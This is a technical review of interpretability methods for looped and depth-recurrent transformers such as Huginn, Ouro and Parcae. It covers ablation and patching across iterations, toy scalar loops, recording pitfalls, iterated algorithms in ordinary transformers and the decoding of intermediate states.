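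None of these update rules includes the iteration number, so a head can behave differently at iterations 3 and 7 only because it reads different states. Geiping and colleagues tried giving the block the iteration number, but the resulting models could not extrapolate. Blayney and colleagues prove that if the states stay bounded, the change in a layer's attention pattern from one iteration to the next is at most proportional to the change in the state it reads. Once the state stops changing, every head repeats the same computation at each iteration.

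### What "ablate head 5" can mean

An instruction to ablate head 5 in a given layer specifies which activity to overwrite in an ordinary transformer, but in a looped model it could refer to at least three experiments.

- **At one iteration.** The head runs normally in all later iterations, where it reads the altered state and may write back what the ablation removed.
- **From iteration $k$ onward.** The head cannot write anything back after that. The experiment measures how much the model still needs from the head once $k-1$ iterations are complete.
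- **At every iteration.** Deleting the head's weights has this effect, because all iterations share them. An edit to shared weights, such as a ROME edit to an MLP in the loop, also acts at every iteration.

The effect of ablating a head at one iteration includes any effect that passes through the same head at later iterations. To exclude those paths, a researcher can hold the head's later outputs at the values they have without the ablation, as in path patching.

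In a re-read loop, a researcher can also intervene on the encoded prompt that enters at each iteration. Replacing it from some iteration onward, without editing the state, tests whether later iterations still depend on the prompt or the state already contains the necessary information.

### A loop with one number

A loop whose state is a single number shows how much the choice of experiment matters. Let

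$$h(t+1)=a\,h(t)+(1-a)\,x$$

with $a=0.5$, eight iterations and $h(0)=0$. This is the linear part of Parcae's rule reduced to one dimension. Each iteration keeps half of the old state and adds half of the input $x$. On the clean prompt, $x=1$ and the state goes through 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on to 0.996. On the corrupted prompt, $x=0$ and the state remains 0.

Suppose we run the clean prompt and overwrite the state after iteration 2 with its corrupted value. The state falls from 0.75 to 0, but each of the remaining six iterations halves the difference, so the output changes by only $0.75/64=0.012$. The same patch after iteration 7 changes the output by 0.496. In general, patching after iteration $k$ changes it by

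$$a^{8-k}(1-a^k)$$

If we instead replace the input, setting $x$ to 0 from iteration 5 onward, the state reaches 0.9375 after four iterations and then halves four times, ending at 0.059. The output changes by 0.94, although the state after iteration 4 was close to the answer the original input would have given. Wang and Reid ran this kind of experiment on Huginn, and the answer switched to that of the new prompt even when they swapped the prompt late in the loop.

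The table gives the change in output for four interventions on the clean run. Skipping an iteration means leaving the state unchanged and going on to the next iteration.

| Iteration | Corrupt the state after it | Corrupt the input at it | Corrupt the input from it onward | Skip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.121 | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.004 |
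| 7 | 0.496 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

Judging by the first two columns, the early iterations hardly matter. Judging by the last column, they all matter equally little, because skipping any one iteration is the same as running the loop seven times instead of eight. Yet skipping all eight leaves the output at 0, a change of 0.996, which is about 32 times the sum of the effects of skipping each one alone.

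Patching the state after iteration 2 lowers the result of iteration 3 from 0.875 to 0.5, so iteration 3 does use that state. The effect on the final output is small because later iterations replace most of what was lost. Measuring the state one iteration after the patch, as well as the final output, would distinguish this case from one where no later iteration uses the patched state.

The size of an early intervention's effect also depends on how long the loop runs. Patching after iteration 2 changes the output by 0.19 if the loop stops after four iterations, but by less than 0.0001 if it runs for 16. Wang and Reid ran Huginn for 16 iterations, half its training average, as did Olszowiec and colleagues, so the effects they measured at a given iteration could differ in a longer run. It helps to report how many iterations follow an intervention as well as how many precede it.

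The value $a=0.5$ is fairly realistic for some models. Blayney and colleagues examined three ordinary language models that other researchers had converted into re-read loops, and found that the spectral radius of the matrix corresponding to $\bar{A}$ was between 0.45 and 0.52. The spectral radius gives the long-run rate at which the slowest-fading part of the state shrinks if only the linear part acts. Attention and MLPs could preserve information for longer than this suggests. The calculation doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the state as it passes through the block.

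### Loops that copy and loops that recompute

Two extreme cases show why a researcher needs to intervene on both the state and the computation. In a pure carry loop, the state starts at $x$ and each iteration copies it:

$$h(0)=x,\qquad h(t+1)=h(t)$$

None of the eight iterations does anything, and skipping any or all of them would leave the output the same. Patching the corrupted state after any iteration still changes the output by 1, which makes every iteration look equally decisive. This happens because the patch detects information that passes through the state at that point, whichever part of the model put it there.

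At the other extreme is a loop that starts at 0 and computes its answer afresh from the prompt each time:

$$h(0)=0,\qquad h(t+1)=x$$

Here, overwriting the state after any iteration except the last has no effect, because the next iteration replaces it. Overwriting it after the last iteration destroys the answer. If "skipping" an iteration means setting its result to 0, skipping any single iteration except the last has no effect, but skipping all of them destroys the answer.

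In a transformer, however, ablating the layers' contributions usually leaves the old state in the residual stream. Even the last iteration then appears dispensable, because iteration 7 has already produced the answer. Only skipping all eight iterations destroys the answer. Conversely, restoring any single iteration while the other seven are off brings the whole answer back, so the iterations behave like the inputs of an OR gate.

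Patching the state and skipping iterations are therefore more informative together than separately. If patching the state has a strong effect and skipping iterations has none, this suggests that the loop is carrying an answer it already has. If patching the state has no effect but skipping all the iterations does, the loop may be recomputing the answer. Trained models can do both at once, for example by copying the name of a country while recomputing its capital, so the tests have to target particular components or directions as well as the whole state.

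### Errors in recording and averaging

Software for recording a layer's activity usually attaches a function, called a hook, that runs whenever the layer runs. In a looped model, the hook runs at every iteration and may overwrite the value it stored before. Wang and Reid note that a standard recorder then keeps only the last iteration's value, without any warning. A researcher who means to patch in activity from iteration 2 may instead insert activity from iteration 16. Similarly, an ablation meant for one iteration will apply to all of them unless the hook that performs it counts its runs.

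A common check is to patch a run's own activity back into it, which should change nothing. In the scalar loop this check could easily miss the recording error, because replacing the state after iteration 2 with the final state, 0.996, changes the output by only 0.004. Comparing the recorded values directly is safer. Wang and Reid check that each layer gives different values at different iterations, and that the last recorded state reproduces the model's own logits.

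Gradient-based methods can also go wrong when a computation is iterated. Huginn's code runs a first group of iterations without tracking gradients, then a second group with tracking. If a researcher requests 16 iterations in the simplest way, all of them go into the first group and every derivative through the loop is exactly zero. Attribution patching would then give the loop's components a score of zero, however important they were. Gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing layers during the backward pass, causes another error because the recomputation triggers the hooks again and makes their count wrong.

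**Mean baselines.** An average over all iterations can be a poor replacement for the state at a single iteration. Suppose half the prompts in the scalar example have $x=1$ and half have $x=0$. After iteration 1, the state is 0.5 on the first kind and 0 on the second, so the neutral value is 0.25. The average over all prompts and all eight iterations is 0.438, much closer to the clean prompt's 0.5. On the dose scale from Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, mean ablation would leave a dose of 0.75 on a clean prompt, so most of the signal would survive. After iteration 8, the neutral value is 0.498, and the same average is slightly below it, giving a dose of −0.12. Averaging separately for each iteration gives a dose of 0 in both cases.

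Averaging over the layers in the block is no better. Blayney and colleagues show that when the state at the end of each iteration stops changing, the state after each layer inside the block stops changing too, but usually at a different value for each layer. In a model that settles like this, pooling the late iterations of one layer does little harm. Pooling is riskier in the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, whose state kept drifting even when they ran it for 128 loops.

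**Random starting states.** Huginn draws a new starting state for every forward pass, so two runs can differ even on the same prompt, which can create or hide an effect. If the clean scalar run starts at 0 and the corrupted run starts at 1, both have a state of 0.5 after iteration 1. Patching that state from one run into the other changes nothing, although one value came from the prompt and the other from the starting state. Both runs should therefore start from the same random state, and repeating the experiment with several other states helps check whether the result depends on that choice.

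**Halting rules.** An intervention may also change how many iterations the model runs. Ouro's exit gate gives a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping after loop $t$ if the model has not stopped already. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use for early stopping, the model stops before the final loop if the accumulated probability reaches a threshold $q$:

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{t}(1-\lambda_j)\geq q$$

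Suppose the first three values of $\lambda$ are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and $q$ is 0.5. The accumulated probabilities are 0.10, 0.37 and 0.75, so the model stops after loop 3. If an ablation in loop 2 raises the second value from 0.3 to 0.5, the accumulated probability after that loop becomes 0.55 and the model stops one loop earlier. The change in its answer then includes the effect of losing loop 3. Running both versions for the same number of loops removes this effect, and the researcher can report the change in the gate separately.

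## Iterated algorithms in the layers of ordinary transformers

The layers of an ordinary transformer do not share weights, but training can still lead several of them to perform nearly the same computation, so that the network repeats one step of an algorithm as the state passes through them. Researchers can't tell from the architecture whether this has happened, so they have to infer it from experiments.

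### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models by zero-ablating each layer's whole contribution, and also swapped neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some. Both interventions did little harm in the middle of the network, and swaps did less harm than deletions.

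These results fit the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that successive layers gradually refine a draft. Lad and colleagues propose that this happens in stages. Early layers join tokens into words and names, the next ones build up features of the text, later ones turn those features into predictions, and the last ones remove unlikely candidates. In the middle layers, a probe could best tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, but the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions, so if these layers refine something, it is not yet the model's prediction.

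Robustness doesn't show that layers repeat a step, as three imaginary networks with eight layers illustrate:

- Each layer halves the distance between the state and the right answer. Deleting one leaves 1/128 of the original error instead of 1/256.
- Each layer reads only the prompt and adds its own piece of evidence. Deleting one loses an eighth of the evidence, although no two layers do the same thing.
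- Each layer adds 1 to a running total. Deleting one gives 7 instead of 8, which is simply wrong, although all the layers are identical.

Swapping neighbours has no effect in any of them. A network can therefore tolerate deletion without repeating anything, and a strictly repeated algorithm can be fragile. Averages over ordinary text are also weak evidence about rare computations. Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens and acknowledge that this may hide effects on particular kinds of token.

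A more direct test is to run layers again, since a group of layers that improves a draft might improve it further on a second pass. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) ran every range of consecutive layers in Gemma 2 2B three times. Accuracy on a test of pronoun resolution fell in every case, sometimes almost to chance. Averaging the repeated states with the original one prevented the damage and raised accuracy from 68.75% to 69.53%, but the standard error was about 1.3 points and the range of layers had been chosen on the same test. Gains on other tests were also small, and Llama-3-8B improved on some tests and got worse on others. These results weakly support the idea that the middle layers apply a reusable step.

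### Models with known repetition

*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared swaps in four models that each run 24 layers but differ in how much they repeat. The first was an ordinary transformer. The second was depth-grown, meaning that training began with a shallow network and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers, which then developed separately. The third looped four layers six times. The fourth had four ordinary layers at each end and, between them, a block of four layers looped four times.

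Swapping layers in the middle hurt the fully looped model much more than the other three, both at predicting the last word of a passage and at tracking the values of variables. Tolerance of swaps is therefore not a sign of repetition. One likely reason for the damage is that neighbouring virtual layers are different members of the four-layer cycle, and each may need the output of the one before. But the model that looped only its middle block was about as robust as the ordinary one, so looping alone does not cause the fragility. Kapl and colleagues attribute the difference to the separate layers at the two ends.

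Other measurements tracked repetition better. In the depth-grown model and both looped models, the relative size of the attention layers' contributions followed a four-layer cycle. Running a four-layer middle block again also helped depth-grown models, which had not been trained to loop, but rarely helped the ordinary model. It up to doubled the depth-grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task. One extra pass brought most of the gain, and more than two often reduced it.

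The four-layer cycle could be left over from copying layers during training, but the benefit of an extra pass is evidence that the block does something worth repeating. Finding out what that is requires testing for a specific algorithm.

### Backward chaining on trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small transformer, with six layers and one attention head per layer, to find paths in trees. Each prompt listed the edges of a 16-node tree, then a goal and the root, and the model had to output the path from the root to the goal. It gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

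Suppose the goal is node 9, whose parent is 4. The parent of 4 is 7, and the parent of 7 is the root, 2. The right first step is from 2 to 7, but the model can find it only by working back from the goal. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, it does so as follows:

1. The head in layer 1 copies each edge's starting node to the position of its end node, so the position for 4 also records 7. The same layer copies the goal, 9, to the last position of the prompt.
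2. The head in layer 2 looks for the edge that ends in 9 and copies its starting node, 4, to the last position.
3. The head in layer 3 does the same with 4 and writes 7. Each later head can climb one more edge, up to five in all.

Linear probes supported the first step. Before layer 1, a probe could hardly recover an edge from the position of its end node (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect), but after layer 1 it recovered every edge.

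Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climb with causal scrubbing. They replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height. For layer 3 in the example, the other tree would also need node 7 two edges above its goal. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance whichever head they replaced.

On longer paths, the account still fitted the first four layers but not the last two. On these paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the partial paths at positions it no longer needs for anything else, such as commas. Patching those positions after layer 4 had no effect on paths of up to four edges and hardly any on paths of five, but a large effect on longer ones, as the account predicts. The last two heads also favour children of the current node that are not dead ends. A head can therefore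 perform the repeated step on one prompt and a different operation on another.

The model had only 1.2 million parameters and was trained on a single task. Each node was represented by different tokens at the start and the end of an edge, which may have made the matching easier to learn. Although training used shuffled edge lists, the analysis covered only lists ordered from the leaves to the root.

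### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that was not built for research. The engine normally searches through possible continuations, but they switched off this search and examined only the 15-layer transformer that proposes a move from a single board position. The transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so it has a separate state for every square.

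In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first. The researchers guessed that this information would be at the square where the third move ends, here h4. They made a small change to each board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, then patched states from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time.

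At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's target square, averaged 0.55.

In later layers the first move's target square became the important one, and a head in layer 12 helps explain the shift. It often attends from the first move's target square to the third move's (from g6 to h4 in the example). Zeroing this one attention weight lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe also identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

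This is good evidence of look-ahead, but weaker evidence of a repeated step, because Jenner and colleagues do not describe the algorithm. They did find heads throughout the network whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and these heads could apply the same operation at several depths. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and uses similar mechanisms at different distances. A repeated step should work this way, although the behaviour varied strongly between positions. Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so their results may not apply to ordinary play.

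Even when look-ahead works, it may not determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapted the logit lens to read a move from every layer of the same network, and found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the right move but the final output did not. Patching, attention ablation and probes gave similar patterns in these puzzles and in solved ones.

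Sandmann and colleagues argue that a learned preference for safe play overrides the result. When they shifted the state at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. But in a general set of puzzles, the network with the same shift also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so the shift does more than remove an override.

Their readouts are also evidence against simple gradual refinement. The ranking of moves in the early and middle layers was almost unrelated to the final ranking. Playing strength rose slowly through the middle of the network, then jumped from an Elo rating of 1,117 after layer 11 to 2,268 at the output.

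### In-context learning as gradient descent

A transformer can learn a rule from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) proposes that each attention layer performs one step of gradient descent on those examples. Each prompt in the study contains $N$ pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ that follow a hidden linear rule, and a new input whose $y$ the model must predict.

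Gradient descent would fit a weight matrix $W$ by repeatedly adding

$$\Delta W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-Wx_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A transformer has nowhere to store $W$, but it can subtract $\Delta W x_i$ from each $y_i$ instead. The altered targets then hold the part of the data that the rule does not yet explain. If $W$ starts at zero, the amount to subtract at position $j$ is

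$$\Delta W x_j=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

An attention head can compute this if it omits the softmax that normally turns match scores into weights. It scores how well the query $x_j$ matches each key $x_i$, multiplies each value $y_i$ by its match score, and adds up the results.

For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow $y=2x$, and a step size of 0.2. The first layer computes $\Delta W=0.1\,(2\cdot1+4\cdot2)=1$. This lowers the targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, and the prediction for a new input of 3 becomes 3. The second layer applies the same formula to the new targets and gets 0.5, which raises the prediction to 4.5. The third raises it to 5.25. Each layer halves the distance between the prediction and the correct answer, 6.

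Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer without softmax, and it performed exactly as well as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs with a different scale from those in training. They also averaged the trained weights with weights they had set by hand to perform the step, after correcting for differences in scale that have no effect. The averaged layer worked equally well, which is good evidence that the trained and hand-built layers used the same mechanism. Deeper models matched gradient descent less closely, because their layers also transformed the inputs in a way that makes learning faster than plain gradient descent. The researchers expected their results to explain only part of in-context learning.

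Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that transformers repeat a step like that of Newton's method rather than gradient descent. They trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture, including softmax, and fitted a readout to each layer to track its predictions. The predictions improved much faster than gradient descent allows, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. This progress matched Newton's method, with each middle layer corresponding to about three iterations.

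For a single input dimension, let $S$ be the sum of the squared inputs and $M$ the current estimate of $1/S$. Newton's method replaces $M$ with $2M-SM^2$, so the relative error becomes

$$1-S(2M-SM^2)=(1-SM)^2$$

An error of 1/2 falls to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. Gradient descent that halves the error at each step would need seven steps to reach 1/256.

The speed of convergence can rule out plain gradient descent but can't identify the algorithm, because, as Fu and colleagues note, others later found a variant of gradient descent that converges as fast as Newton's method. The two groups also trained different architectures, so each could be right about its own models.

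Neither result shows how large language models learn from examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the earlier experiments trained models specifically for in-context learning, whereas language models acquire this ability from ordinary text. They found that in-context learning and gradient descent in actual language models responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the output probabilities in different ways. They consider it an open question whether the two are equivalent.

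### Editing an intermediate value

These studies made progress because the researchers already knew an algorithm for the task, and so knew which intermediate values to look for, such as the node two edges above the goal or the third move in a chess puzzle. In the tree and chess networks, they could then intervene on those values and check the effect against a prediction. The evidence for gradient descent and Newton's method comes mostly from comparing predictions and weights, which is one reason the dispute has been hard to settle.

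In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They used probes to read the network's planned moves from its state. When they edited the state to represent a different plan, the network's behaviour changed to match. Sandmann and colleagues cite this study and later work by Taufeeque and colleagues as evidence that networks can learn planning algorithms that affect their output.

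The same kind of edit could test whether successive layers repeat a step. If they do, the next layer should apply that step even to a value it would not normally receive. In the tree example, replacing the 7 that layer 3 writes with a node from another branch should make layer 4 write that node's parent. The scrubbing experiment did not test this because it only exchanged outputs that should represent the same node.

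In the regression example, the remaining targets after the first layer are 1 and 2, and the prediction is 3. If a researcher changed those targets back to 2 and 4, the next layer should raise the prediction to 6 instead of 4.5, and further layers should bring it close to 9. A network that instead worked from a separate copy of the original examples would still approach 6.

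## Decoding depth-recurrent language models

In a model that repeats its layers, researchers can decode the state after every iteration and plot how the readout changes. If the model solves a problem in steps, the intermediate results might appear in order along this curve. They did in some small looped models, but not in the recurrent model Huginn. Such curves are hard to compare because they depend on the decoder, the layer and how the model learned its task.

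### Two readouts of Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to return only the answer. They ran its four looped layers, R1 to R4, for 16 iterations. After every layer, they decoded the last token's state with both the logit lens and the coda lens, which passes the state through the coda (the two layers after the loop) before applying the output weights.

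On 100 questions, which layers were readable depended on the lens. With the logit lens, many of the top five tokens were numbers after R1, R2 and R3, but almost none were after R4. With the coda lens, nearly all were numbers after R4, and almost none were after R1 or R2. For example, the logit lens decoded one R4 state as "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded it as "6", "5" and "1".

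The coda decodes R4's output best, as expected, because it normally receives only that state. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4's output has an unusual format because it goes both to the coda and back into R1. A curve drawn through all the layers therefore rises and falls once per iteration, even if the model never loses any information. Following a single layer across iterations is safer.

Lu and colleagues did this with R3 for the logit lens and R4 for the coda lens. They chose 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. If the model worked in steps, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7. On average, both results rose quickly in the first few iterations, and the final result ranked higher. In most examples, the two swapped ranks at around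 iteration 6. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating the answer in light of the intermediate result, but they leave testing this to later work.

More iterations also helped little on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 iterations to 4.9% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. When Huginn could write out its reasoning, it reached 24.9% under the same strict scoring.

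### Why a missing intermediate result is weak evidence

Lu and colleagues say their results do not rule out stepwise reasoning. The curves have one point per iteration, but each iteration runs four layers, so the model could complete both steps between two points. It could also work out 6 at an earlier token, which they did not decode, or store it in a form that does not raise the score of the word "6".

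The comparison token was also a poor control. Lu and colleagues compared the two results with the word "the", but the model was promoting digits in general, so 6 would probably have outranked "the" even if the model had never computed it. A digit unrelated to the question would have been a better control.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows that a decoder can miss information that is present. The test gave the looped model Ouro-1.4B ten versions of each word problem. The versions differed only in the last digit of one number, so any difference between their later states had to come from that digit. After subtracting the average of the ten states, a probe at the last token of the prompt identified the digit 92% to 97% of the time. An ordinary probe, which received one prompt at a time, identified it 15% to 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The state contained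 the digit, but the digit's effect on it was small compared with the differences between questions. This test used probes instead of lenses, but it is a good reason not to treat a failed readout as evidence that the information is absent.

A successful probe for $a+b$ is ambiguous too, because it might calculate the sum from separate traces of $a$ and $b$. Irrelevant numbers and even a colour word left traces in the same state. To test this, Shalev Merin used problems with the answer $a+b-c$ and matching problems with the answer $a-b-c$, then removed what the inputs and the answer could explain separately. The remaining signal fitted $a+b$ better in the problems that added $b$ and $a-b$ better in those that subtracted it.

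This signal explained less than 1% of the remaining variance. It appeared at the first digit of the answer, and the result before the answer began was unclear. The signal could also come from a model that finds the answer first and then adds $c$ back. Ouro may therefore represent the intermediate result, but the evidence does not show that the model uses it.

Intermediate results are much clearer in models that learned a task with many steps. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) studies small looped models that follow chains of facts stored in their weights. The prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and training rewards only the last entity in the chain. Probes found the intermediate entities in the order of the chain as the number of iterations increased. Replacing the representation of one entity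 usually changed the next two after a single further iteration. An iteration in this model, which is one pass through four layers, can therefore complete more than one step.

*Inside the Loop* (2026) reports a similar result for models that follow a path from node to node, where successive iterations perform successive steps. Looped transformers can therefore learn to reason in steps. Huginn answered only 19% of the full set of arithmetic questions correctly, so its intermediate results may be missing more because it is weak at arithmetic than because it is looped.

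### States that settle into a cycle

A layer's state is easier to interpret across iterations if it eventually stops changing. In tests by Blayney and colleagues, each layer's state quickly settled at its own value in Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama.

A loop with two layers shows why the values differ. The first layer halves the state and the second adds 1. Starting from 0, the state after the first layer is 0, 0.5, 0.75, approaching 1, and the state after the second is 1, 1.5, 1.75, approaching 2. Each layer has its own fixed point, and the state ends up alternating between them. The same holds for any loop that settles. If the whole block returns a state $x$ to $x$, and the first layer turns $x$ into $y$, then the remaining layers turn $y$ back into $x$, and the first layer produces $y$ again.

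Blayney and colleagues' proof that attention settles along with the states starts from the match scores. Before the softmax, the match score between two positions is proportional to $x_i^{\top}Mx_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are their states and $M$ combines the head's query and key weights. If the next iteration changes the states to $x'_i$ and $x'_j$, the product changes by

$$x_i'^{\top}Mx'_j-x_i^{\top}Mx_j=(x'_i-x_i)^{\top}Mx'_j+x_i^{\top}M(x'_j-x_j)$$

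Each term on the right multiplies the change in one state by the other state. So if the states stay bounded, the score must stop changing when the states stop changing. With $M=1$ and states of 2 and 3, the score is 6. Raising both states by 0.1 increases the score to 6.51, while raising them by 0.01 increases it to about 6.05. The softmax can enlarge such differences only by a limited factor.

The proof relies on the loop using the same $M$ every time. In an ordinary transformer, the next layer has different weights and may attend to different positions even if the state is unchanged. The converse of the result does not hold, since attention can stay similar while the state changes. Ouro-1.4B's attention patterns stayed similar over eight loops while its state kept drifting, but they changed in later loops.

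Supplying the prompt again at every iteration helps a model settle. In tests on untrained networks, Blayney and colleagues found no stable design without it, and Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers was unstable even with it. They also trained small models, setting the fraction of the old state that the linear part of the loop keeps. At 0.25, the models behaved consistently beyond the 16 iterations allowed in training, but at 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse.

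Even a regular cycle in the form of the state can look like forgetting. In Ouro's later loops, the logit lens's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell in the early layers and recovered towards the end of each loop. Ouro has no coda, so the state has to be ready for the output weights at the end of every loop. Blayney and colleagues think that the early layers of the next loop turn the state back into a form suited to further processing.

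### When the prediction stops changing

Olszowiec and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing layers by decoding only at the end of each iteration, with the model's own output layers. They tested eight models on maths problems and other prompts. Other researchers had made two of these by converting ordinary models into looped ones: LoopUS from Qwen3-1.7B, and Rec-OLMo from OLMo-2.

For each token of an answer, they recorded the decision iteration, after which the top prediction never changes again. If the top predictions over six iterations are 6, 7, 6, 7, 7 and 7, the decision iteration is the fourth. They also called a state settled if its last steps were on average less than a quarter as large as its first ones. These are the results on maths problems from the MATH dataset:

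| Model | Iterations run | Tokens whose state settled | Tokens decided at iteration 1 | Iteration by which 90% were decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 10% | 82% | 3 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 40% | 83% | 2 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 94% | 89% | 2 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 92% | 90% | 2 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 100% | 34% | 2 |
| Parcae | 8 | 100% | 90% | 2 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 100% | 88% | 2 |
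| Huginn | 16 | 98% | 42% | 8 |

The Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo decided 76% to 89% of answer tokens at the first iteration, averaged over four sets of prompts. But these figures include every answer token, even easily predicted wording, so they do not show that the models solved the problems that early.

A model's state and its top prediction also do not always settle together. In Ouro-1.4B, the prediction usually settled immediately while the state kept changing. In Huginn, the state settled for almost every token, but the top prediction changed 1.35 times per token on average during the iterations.

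In the six models that settled on an answer early, 73% to 88% of the total change in output probabilities came after that point. Some of this later change only made the model more confident, but later iterations can also change what the model attends to. When a passage stated the answer to a question, Ouro-1.4B at first gave it only about an eighth of the attention it would have received under an even spread. Two iterations later, it received about twice the even share.

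### Whether more iterations help

Olszowiec and colleagues also measured how well each iteration predicted the next token of the prompt, where the right answer is known. On MATH prompts, Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0%, with nearly all of the gain by iteration 10. The base Ouro models did best at iteration 3 or 4. They were trained with four loops, and running two more lowered Ouro-1.4B's accuracy from 60.5% to 58.0%.

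The Ouro-Thinking models, which had further training in reasoning, predicted prompts best at iteration 1 or 2 on most datasets. In the smaller model, later loops corrected 7.0% of tokens and spoiled 9.1%. But predicting a prompt is different from solving the problem it contains. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) cites a test by Ouro's developers in which Ouro-2.6B-Thinking scored 19.0 on a set of olympiad problems with one loop and 68.6 with two. Someone who chose the number of loops from the prompt-prediction curve might have stopped too early.

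Agreement with the final answer can also be misleading. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) compared Huginn's answers at iterations 4 and 32 on 128 science questions. Of the 101 answers that changed, 23 became right, 27 became wrong, and 51 went from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy therefore fell slightly, even though agreement with the final answer reaches 100% at the last iteration by definition. The extra iterations did help on 128 questions from a broader test, where 24 answers became right and 7 became wrong.

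### Whether heads change their roles

If a head did a different job at each iteration, researchers would have to interpret each iteration separately. Olszowiec and colleagues used eight statistics to summarise where each head attends, including how much it attends to the previous token and how widely it spreads its attention. They divided how much these statistics changed across iterations by how much they differed between heads. A ratio of 0 means that a head never changes, and a ratio of 1 means that it changes as much as two heads differ.

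The ratio ranged from 0.02 in Rec-OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B, so heads mostly kept their roles. About half of the movement was shared by all heads, and its size closely followed the size of the change in the state, consistent with Blayney and colleagues' proof.

The test covered only the last layer of each loop, and it measured where heads attend, not what they copy. A head that follows a chain of facts could keep the same role while retrieving a different entity in each iteration. Stable attention therefore does not mean that later iterations repeat the same step on the same content.

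### The readout blind spot

A readout can also miss a property of the state that affects later iterations. Most models normalise the state before decoding it, which removes its overall size. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, call this the readout blind spot. Multiplying the state $h$ by any positive number leaves the prediction unchanged, so the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ has no slope in that direction:

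$$\nabla_h\mathcal{L}(h)\cdot h=0$$

Training on the prediction at every iteration therefore does not directly constrain the size of the state. The loss at later iterations can affect it indirectly, but this effect weakens as the state grows.

The size of the state matters because many transformer layers read a normalised copy of the state but add their output to the original. For example, the states (1, 0) and (100, 0) are the same after normalisation, so a layer adds the same update to both, say (0, 1). This turns the small state by 45 degrees and the large one by 0.6 degrees.

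Sharma and Vu trained looped models with 44 million and 129 million parameters and four iterations. The table gives the average length of the final state vector.

| Training | 44 million parameters | 129 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the last iteration, normalised readout | 5,674 | 5,997 |
| Loss on every iteration, normalised readout | 39,207 | 56,051 |
| Loss on every iteration, readout without normalisation | 44 | 77 |
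| Loss on every iteration, normalised readout, penalty on size | 17 | 22 |

Supervising every iteration did not stop the lengths from growing. They varied widely between training runs, but either penalising length directly or using a readout without normalisation always kept them small.

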